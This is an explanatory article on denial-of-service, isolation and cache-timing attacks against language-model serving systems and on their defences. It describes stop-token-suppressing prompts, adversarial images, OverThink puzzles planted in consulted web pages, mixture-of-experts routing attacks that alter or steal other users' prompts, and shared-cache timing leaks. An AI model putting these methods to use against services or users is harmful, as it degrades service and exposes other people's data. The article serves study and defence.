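Suppose a model has a 1 in 300 chance of stopping after each token, so its answers average 300 tokens. It will reach a 1,024-token limit about 3% of the time. If an attacker lowers the chance of stopping to 1 in 10,000, the model will reach the limit about 90% of the time.

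Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, used the parameters of 13 open models to search for short prompts with this effect. If pᵢ is the probability that the model stops at position i, their search minimizes

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

over all N positions up to the limit, since nobody can predict where the model would otherwise have stopped. A second term favours prompts that fit well with the text the model is likely to write next. Without it, the model might never enter the kind of long continuation for which the search had prepared the prompt.

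The resulting prompts were 32 tokens long and mostly meaningless. The table gives the average length of prompt and answer together for four of the models:

| Model | Limit | Ordinary prompts | Sponge examples | New attack | New attack reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 2,048 | 622 | 1,278 | 2,019 | 95% |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 285 | 3,952 | 95% |
| Alpaca | 1,024 | 179 | 834 | 954 | 92% |
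| Vicuna | 1,024 | 313 | 600 | 789 | 60% |

The attack was less reliable when the models chose their words more randomly. At a temperature of 0.1, a low randomness setting, StableLM reached its limit 98% of the time, but at 0.7 only 33% of the time. One unexpected word can lead the model back to an ordinary answer, which ends normally. These models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

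### Longer answers from images and documents

Images give an attacker finer control than text, and a small perturbation to an image can also delay the stop token. An early version of this attack, Verbose Images, made the answers of four vision-language models about eight times as long on average. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed for answers of at least 10,000 tokens from LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. With ε = 4/255, they succeeded more than 70% of the time. Average running time rose by a factor of more than 200 for DeepSeek-VL and about 400 for the other three.

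Increases this large depend on short normal answers and a high limit on output length. If time grows in proportion to length, a 400-fold increase to 10,000 tokens implies a normal answer of about 25 tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the same attack could have increased the time only about 40-fold.

The researchers had full access to all four models, and their images transferred poorly to models with a different design. Attackers with less access have had less success. Gu and colleagues cite VLMInferSlow, an attack that only sends queries to the model and lengthened its answers by at most 128%. Even that attack needs the model's probabilities for each token, as *ChronoPatch* (2026) points out, and many services don't reveal these.

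Attackers can also raise costs by making a model reason for longer before it answers, and most of the extra text need not appear in the answer. In the OverThink attack, a third party plants a distracting puzzle in a web page or document that the model consults. The model spends up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens but still answers the user's question correctly, so an operator who checks only the quality of answers would miss the attack.

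A large increase in one component's running time does not always slow the whole system as much. If a component normally accounts for a share s of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the system becomes

1 + s(A − 1)

times slower. Gu and colleagues give the example of an attack on a driving system's tracker, which follows objects from one video frame to the next. The tracker became 454 times slower but the whole camera system only 28 times slower, which fits a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the time. In a car even a small delay can be dangerous, whereas a chatbot's user may not notice it.

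### Whose request slows down

On most commercial services, the attacker pays for long answers and has to wait for them. Other users may also have to wait, depending on how the server shares its hardware. Dong and colleagues tested this on a rented Hugging Face server running StableLM. When 1 user in 10, or 5 in 100, sent attack prompts, the others waited much longer, and the server completed very few requests per minute. The server took no longer than before to compute an ordinary answer, so the added delay came from waiting in the queue.

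In February 2026, Wang, Fan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They ran the model Qwen3-8B with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Even when 50–75% of requests came from a strong length attack, other users waited only 3–5.7% longer for the first word of their answers and about 7% longer for each later word.

They credit continuous batching, a method that modern serving software uses to save computing time. Older software started a batch of requests together and waited for the longest to finish. With continuous batching, the server reconsiders the batch after every token and gives each free place to the next request in the queue. A very long answer keeps one place occupied while short requests come and go in the others. If the batch has B places and the server needs time T to read the attacker's prompt, the expected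 extra wait for another user is at most

T / B

however long the attacker's answer becomes. For T = 100 milliseconds and B = 16, this is about 6 milliseconds. The result holds only if the server has spare places and enough memory. A server that was already nearly full would not meet these conditions, which may explain the long queues that Dong and colleagues saw.

### When the shared memory is full

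The places in a batch become free again, but a running request's KV cache grows with every token and stays in memory until the request ends. At the rate calculated earlier for LFM2-2.6B, a 300-token answer takes about 5 megabytes and a 10,000-token answer about 164 megabytes. All requests share one fixed pool of memory, so enough long answers can fill it.

First-come, first-served scheduling then makes the shortage worse. Suppose the pool has 30 free blocks, the first request in the queue needs 40, and the ten behind it need 5 each. Six of the smaller requests would fit, but the server admits none because it admits requests in order. They all wait until a running request finishes and releases its memory.

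Running requests can also outgrow the pool of cache memory. The server then removes one, usually the newest, and returns it to the front of the queue. Current versions of vLLM discard that request's cache and later recompute it from the beginning. A few extra tokens from one customer can therefore make the server recompute thousands of tokens for another.

Wang, Fan and colleagues built an attack that aims to keep the memory nearly full, instead of simply asking for the longest possible answers. It delays other users' answers without changing their content. The table gives the average time, in seconds, that other users waited for the first word:

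| Model | No attack | Most effective earlier attack | New attack, plain prompts | New attack, prompts that prolong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

With plain prompts, the wait was about 75 times as long as normal for Qwen and 742 times for Gemma. On DeepSeek, one earlier attack caused a longer delay than the new attack with plain prompts, presumably because the long answers it produced happened to fill the memory too. This weakens the paper's claim that earlier attacks hardly affect other users. The same prompt can therefore slow the sender's own request or other people's, depending on how much memory is free.

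The researchers used their own server and default vLLM settings, with no per-customer memory quota and no prompt filter. The attacker also had to use the timing of streamed words to infer how full the memory was, with a program trained on a matching system. The researchers do not claim the attack works on every service, and they did not try it on a public one. Spreading the model over more graphics processors weakened an attack of fixed strength, and with eight processors the attack failed.

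### Caps, quotas and fair queues

Each defence limits a different resource:

| Defence | Effect on costly answers | Effect on delays for others | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on answer length | Limits the cost of each answer | Frees memory sooner | Cuts off long answers and difficult reasoning |
| Memory quota per customer | Limits how much one customer can run at once | Stops one customer from filling the memory | Heavy users wait or have requests refused |
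| Fair queue | Almost none | Prevents most blocking in the queue | People with long documents may wait longer |

A length cap is the most dependable protection against stop-token attacks because it does not have to recognize them, which detectors often fail to do. Dong and colleagues found that a filter for improbable text would also block too many ordinary prompts, while the plain prompts in the 2026 attack would pass through it. Asking the model to be brief cannot replace a cap, since the model may still produce a long answer.

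The right cap on output length depends on the task. A translation model can have a tight cap, because a 50-character sentence rarely needs a translation of thousands of characters. But one study of 1,455 public translation models found that 1,370 allowed 500–600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. A tight cap is harder to set for a reasoning model, because the operator can't know in advance how hard the next legitimate question will be. A cap on each answer also does not limit the total output of an agent that calls a model many times. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that used misleading tool descriptions to draw agents into long series of calls, raising the cost of a query up to 658-fold. Preventing this requires a budget for the whole task.

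Quotas protect other users better if they count memory or tokens instead of requests, since a few requests that use a lot of either can slow the service for everyone. They must also apply to the person or company behind an account, because an attacker can open several accounts. A single limit shared by all unidentified users avoids this problem but also blocks honest ones. In a simulated image-recognition service under attack from many false identities, such a limit cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but raised the share of honest unidentified requests rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

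Fair queues address the scheduling problem directly. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the Virtual Token Counter, which counts each customer's tokens and gives priority to the customer who has used the least. A customer with many long requests then mostly delays their own. But *Equinox* (2025) objects that equal token counts can place very different demands on the hardware, so the shares may not be fair in practice. Running requests also keep their memory, and other users' answers may still appear slowly after they start. A fair queue also doesn't reduce the operator's costs, because the server still computes the long answers to all the requests it admits.

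## Inputs that affect other users' requests, 2024–2026

A user's answer should not depend on what other users send to the same server. Requests that need a lot of computation can delay other users' answers without changing them. From 2024, researchers also found requests that could change another user's answer, stop it almost entirely or reveal what that user had sent. Most of these requests were valid on their own, so a filter that checks requests one at a time would let them through.

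### Competing for an expert

Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts, which saves computation by running only part of the model for each token. A layer contains n small networks, the experts. For a token z, the layer gives each expert a weight, keeps the k highest and outputs

g₁(z)e₁(z) + … + gₙ(z)eₙ(z)

where eᵢ(z) is an expert's result and gᵢ(z) its weight, which is zero for experts outside the top k. The open model Mixtral-8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses about 12.9 billion for any one token.

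If most tokens prefer the same expert, the others sit idle. Many implementations therefore limit the number of tokens each expert can process. For a batch of N tokens, the limit is

k · C · N / n

rounded to a whole number. The operator chooses C, and C = 1 leaves just enough room if the tokens spread evenly.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that the limit on how many tokens each expert can take from a batch can make one user's answer depend on another's input. Suppose a batch contains two inputs of two tokens each, and each of two experts has room for two tokens. All four tokens prefer the first expert, and the software assigns them in order. The first input's tokens fill that expert, so the software drops the second input's tokens, which skip the expert and pass to the next layer unchanged. If the first input's tokens had preferred the other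 expert, the second input's tokens would have reached the first expert, so the second user may get a different answer to the same text.

The researchers tested this on Mixtral with a batch of eight 12-token requests. In one, the victim asked for 1 + 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven. A random search altered the attacker's tokens and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. By the 60th round, the attacker's tokens had filled an expert that the victim's request used, and the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. A small shift in probability was enough, because the model had initially given 2 a probability of 26% and 1 about 20%.

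The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who could see the model's scores and always placed the victim's request last. The attack failed when the victim's request came first. Mixtral has no default limit on tokens per expert, so the researchers had to add one of 38. The attack worked when each expert had room for 20% or 40% of the batch, but failed at 50% or more.

| Routing | Exposed | Reason |
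|---|---|---|
| Tokens choose experts, no limit | No | Every token reaches the experts it prefers |
| Tokens choose experts, with a limit | Yes | Other requests can fill an expert first |
| Experts choose tokens | Yes | Tokens from all requests compete for places |

With the third kind of routing, an attacker may also be able to read another user's text. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues recovered a victim's entire prompt from a two-layer version of Mixtral, using an average of 100 queries per token. A 50-token prompt would take about 5,000 queries, each processed in the same batch as the victim's prompt. The attack also relied on how a particular GPU routine handles tied scores.

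Removing the experts' capacity limit is the surest fix because it makes routing independent of the batch, but it wastes memory and computation. Hayes and colleagues also tried randomizing the order of requests, raising the capacity limit, and choosing experts at random in proportion to their weights. Each of these stopped the random search attack, but none guarantees protection, and they expected gradient-based attacks to be much stronger.

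### Testing requests in combination

Software bugs can also break isolation, and some appear only when certain requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) presents GRIEF, a tool for finding such bugs. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see which make it fail. A conventional fuzzer varies one file or request at a time, whereas GRIEF varies a whole timetable of requests, including when each arrives and whether the user cancels it. It keeps the timetables that produce unusual delays, memory use or answers, and builds new ones from them.

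A changed answer does not prove that there is a bug, because rounding can tip a model between two almost equally likely words. GRIEF therefore replays the requests and finds the first token that differs. It then computes

Δ = log p(new token) − log p(original token)

using the probabilities from the replay. If Δ is small and the original token is still among the likeliest, GRIEF dismisses the case. Probabilities of 41% and 40% give a Δ of about 0.02, while 90% and 1% give 4.5, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

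The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and on SGLang, another widely used open-source serving program. The text of their May 2026 paper counts 15 findings, but its table lists 13:

| Type of fault | Found | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers or failed isolation | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdowns for other users | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes | 2 | 1 |

Two of the ten confirmed faults had received CVE numbers, which identify publicly known security flaws. A later University of Maryland announcement, *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, reports 16 findings, of which ten were confirmed and four had CVE numbers.

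Most of the tests used a model with only half a billion parameters on a fast graphics processor, so the server was not overloaded. This suggests that the serving software was the cause. But the researchers tested only their own servers, and a commercial service may have rate limits, monitoring or separation between customers that would reduce the harm.

### A wrong answer with a disputed cause

To study corrupted answers, Zhao and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on arithmetic word problems. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the suspected fault. One problem required adding 24, 48 and 15. The model answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but in all ten trials with the trigger it left out the 24 and answered 63. The wrong answer was fluent and the server reported no error, so a user would have had no warning.

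They attributed this to stale data in the KV cache. Zyz3366 (2026), in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, the report behind the CVE record, warned that one user's conversation could even appear word for word in another's answer. The record is now disputed. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, notes that the proposed patch did not fix the problem and quotes a third party who considers the behaviour normal. GCVE (2026), another public register, also listed the record as disputed after an August update.

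According to the third party, the cause may be rounding. vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and the graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order for each grouping. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101. If such a difference changes one word early in an answer, the rest of the answer may change too.

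Small variations of this kind occur in commercial services. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports sending the same text 25 times to an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. The first number in the vector varied by about 0.5%.

One experiment in GRIEF fits the rounding explanation. Replacing the triggering text with unrelated text left the victim's wrong answer exactly the same, so the content of the other user's text evidently did not determine it. GRIEF argues that normal concurrency could not be the cause because answers remained stable alongside a normal request, but that request may have produced a different grouping and therefore different rounding.

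vLLM has a mode designed to keep the batch from affecting the result, which could help settle the question. vLLM's *[Feature]: Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025) lists basic support for it by October 2025, with work remaining. If the wrong answers persisted in a fully working version of this mode, rounding differences between batches could not explain them. Until then, the count of ten confirmed faults is also in some doubt, since it includes this one.

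A different vLLM bug did expose other users' data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a calculation whose result could be too large for its storage and wrap around to a wrong value. The software then read from the wrong place, and a user could receive part or all of another user's result from the same batch. vLLM fixed this in version 0.27.0.

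*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) induces memory errors to redirect one request to another request's cached data. This is a hardware attack and does not involve an adversarial input.

### One client stops the others

In GRIEF's most striking slowdown, eight clients sent ordinary requests to a vLLM server, and the median wait for the first word of an answer was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent a valid but disruptive request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first word, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. When the ninth client stopped, the median wait fell to 12.2 milliseconds.

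Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold increase in waiting time, although the two medians give a factor of about 1,550. Both figures leave out the requests that received no response, so the actual problem is worse.

The disruptive request increased the work of the central program that schedules every request, and the operating system kept suspending that program. The graphics processor was idle during each suspension. This differs from the queueing delays caused by long answers, and fair queues would not have helped because the program that applies them was not running.

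The crash the researchers studied in detail affected SGLang servers using adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for a customer or task. A server can keep only a few adapters loaded at once. Certain combinations of valid requests made the scheduler's list of adapters differ from those loaded, and the server shut down. GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes.

The server crashed some time after the requests that caused the failure. It processed other requests normally in between, so its logs gave little indication of the cause. Because GRIEF had recorded the exact timing, the researchers could reproduce the crash on a fresh server in about ten seconds.

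Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes another crash that takes several requests to trigger, this one in vLLM. The crash cuts off every client until the operator restarts the affected process.

### What a fast reply reveals

A server can leak information even when every answer is correct. When a new request begins with text that is already in the KV cache, the reply starts sooner. If strangers share the cache, a fast reply suggests that someone else has recently sent that text. An attacker can use this to test a guess, such as whether anyone has asked about a particular confidential document, but can't use it to read the text.

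OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), a notice about this leak in vLLM, reports that timing separated reused text from new text almost perfectly when the matching part was long enough. Given one reply of each kind, an attacker who guessed that the faster one reused text would be right about 99% of the time. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-46570*, vLLM patched the leak in version 0.9.0.

Commercial services had the same weakness. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* compared response times for prompts the service might have cached with those for new prompts, using 250 samples per test. It found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The timing signal was weaker for shorter prompts and shorter matches but did not clearly depend on model size.

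The usual remedy is to give each customer a separate section of the cache. vLLM divides text into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and finds each block by a key. If H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, the keys are

key₁ = H(salt, block₁), key₂ = H(key₁, block₂), …

The salt is a value that the operator can attach to each request. Each key depends on the one before, so the keys of two customers with different salts never match, even when the customers send identical text. vLLM leaves the salt off by default, so upgrading alone does not separate an operator's customers.

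Several companies now limit sharing to a single organization, workspace or account. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) points out that this still doesn't separate all users, because resellers and apps often serve many people through one account.

### Why hiding the speed-up fails

With separate caches, a server must process the same text again for each customer. To avoid this, some researchers proposed sharing the cache but delaying any reply that benefits from it, so that the reply takes as long as one to new text. The provider would still save computing time.

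Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that when a server saves time by reusing tokens, the requests queued behind also finish sooner. In one test, reusing 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68–69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker who sent those requests can therefore detect the saving even if the server delays the first reply.

They measured the leak by the attacker's advantage:

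P(attacker answers "cached" if it is) − P(attacker answers "cached" if it isn't)

An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than guessing, and 1 means the attacker is always right. On the researchers' own vLLM server, with recorded traffic at up to half the server's capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The attacker answered "cached" in 732 of 733 cases when the text was cached and in 1 of 782 when it wasn't.

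Even at this accuracy, a positive result can be misleading if the guessed text was unlikely to be cached. Assuming a false alarm rate of 0.61%, a cautious upper limit, the researchers calculated that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is cached, but may be right only 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is. The attack was also less reliable on busier servers, which had often deleted the cached text before the attacker could test for it.

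On an idle server, random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the test, to lower the advantage to 0.1. That is often more time than the cache saves.

Sun and Xiao also proved a general limit. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text, and a defence limits the attacker's advantage to ε for any one of them. If waiting times range from zero to R, sharing the text can shorten an ordinary user's average wait by at most

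R · k · ε

With R = 10 seconds, k = 5 and ε = 0.001, a user can gain at most 0.05 seconds. At ε = 0 the gain is zero, because a user who benefits from a stranger's text can also detect it. The provider could still save energy by skipping the repeated work and holding every reply until it would otherwise have been ready. The proof covers accounts within normal rate limits and does not extend to mixture-of-experts models.

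They therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. A reseller, for example, would have to pass on a different salt for each of its customers, since the provider sees only the reseller's account.

### When two caches disagree

A salt protects users only if every cache uses it in its keys. Large services often have two kinds of cache, one inside each server and one that all the servers share. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (September 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues found that the shared cache could lose distinctions that the servers' own caches kept. They examined three programs that connect vLLM to a shared cache. All three built their keys from the text and a rough description of the model, leaving out the salt, the adapter and the version of the weights.

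An attacker on a different server, with a list of 100 possible prompts, identified the victim's prompt 93% of the time, even though the victim had used a salt to protect against timing attacks. With ten or fewer candidates, the attacker was always right.

Incomplete keys can also produce wrong answers without an attack. In one test, two adapters classified film reviews in opposite ways. When a request for one adapter received cached data from the other, accuracy fell from 94% to 64%. The test used adapters chosen to disagree as much as possible, so most real combinations should do less damage. Cached data from a model with less precise weights changed the wording of most answers but did not significantly lower accuracy. Data stored in the wrong number format, however, reduced accuracy on reasoning problems to zero.

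How often this happens depends on how the operator distributes requests. In a test with four servers, 10% of requests received data from the wrong configuration when the operator balanced the load among all four. This almost never happened when similar requests went to the same server, which could usually find the text in its own cache. New servers are particularly exposed because they start with an empty cache and rely on the shared one.

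The fix is to include everything that matters in the key. Let x be the text and c the configuration, including the adapter, weights, number format and salt. For any two configurations, complete keys satisfy

Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

whenever c₁ and c₂ would produce different cached data or their users may not share. The labels must also mean the same thing on every server. If two servers number the same adapter differently, they lose legitimate sharing, and if the label is only a file name, replacing the file leaves the old data in use.

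Song and colleagues added complete keys to vLLM and SGLang, which stopped the unsafe sharing they had identified and added no measurable delay when a server found the right data in its cache. The main drawback is the extra storage. The same twelve texts took 214 megabytes with one configuration and 856 with four. When the cache was too small for all the copies, the wait for the first word rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds, and capacity fell from 42 requests per second to 15.

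### Fixes and remaining tests

Developers have fixed some of these faults, while others remain disputed or depend on the operator's settings:

| Fault | Status |
|---|---|
| vLLM cache timing leak | Patched in 0.9.0, but separating customers requires a salt |
| vLLM returning another user's result | Fixed in 0.27.0 |
| GRIEF's changed answers in vLLM | Disputed, and the proposed patch did not work |
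| GRIEF's vLLM slowdown and SGLang crash | Reported to the developers |
| SGLang's shared cache ignoring the salt | Present in 0.5.8.post1, fixed by 0.5.20 |
| Incomplete keys in vLLM's shared caches | Song and colleagues built and tested a fix |

Tests that look only for crashes miss many such faults. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) studied reported bugs in five serving programs and, according to Zhao and colleagues, found that more than 35% caused something other than a crash. Tests that check a model's answers can also miss these faults if they send only one request at a time.

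GRIEF can find failures that nobody predicted, but only among the combinations it happens to try. The checker that Song and colleagues built keeps the text fixed, changes one setting and reports a fault if the cached data changes while the key stays the same. It doesn't depend on lucky timing, but it can check only the settings that someone has listed. When the researchers deliberately left one of the listed settings out of the keys, the checker found the omission.
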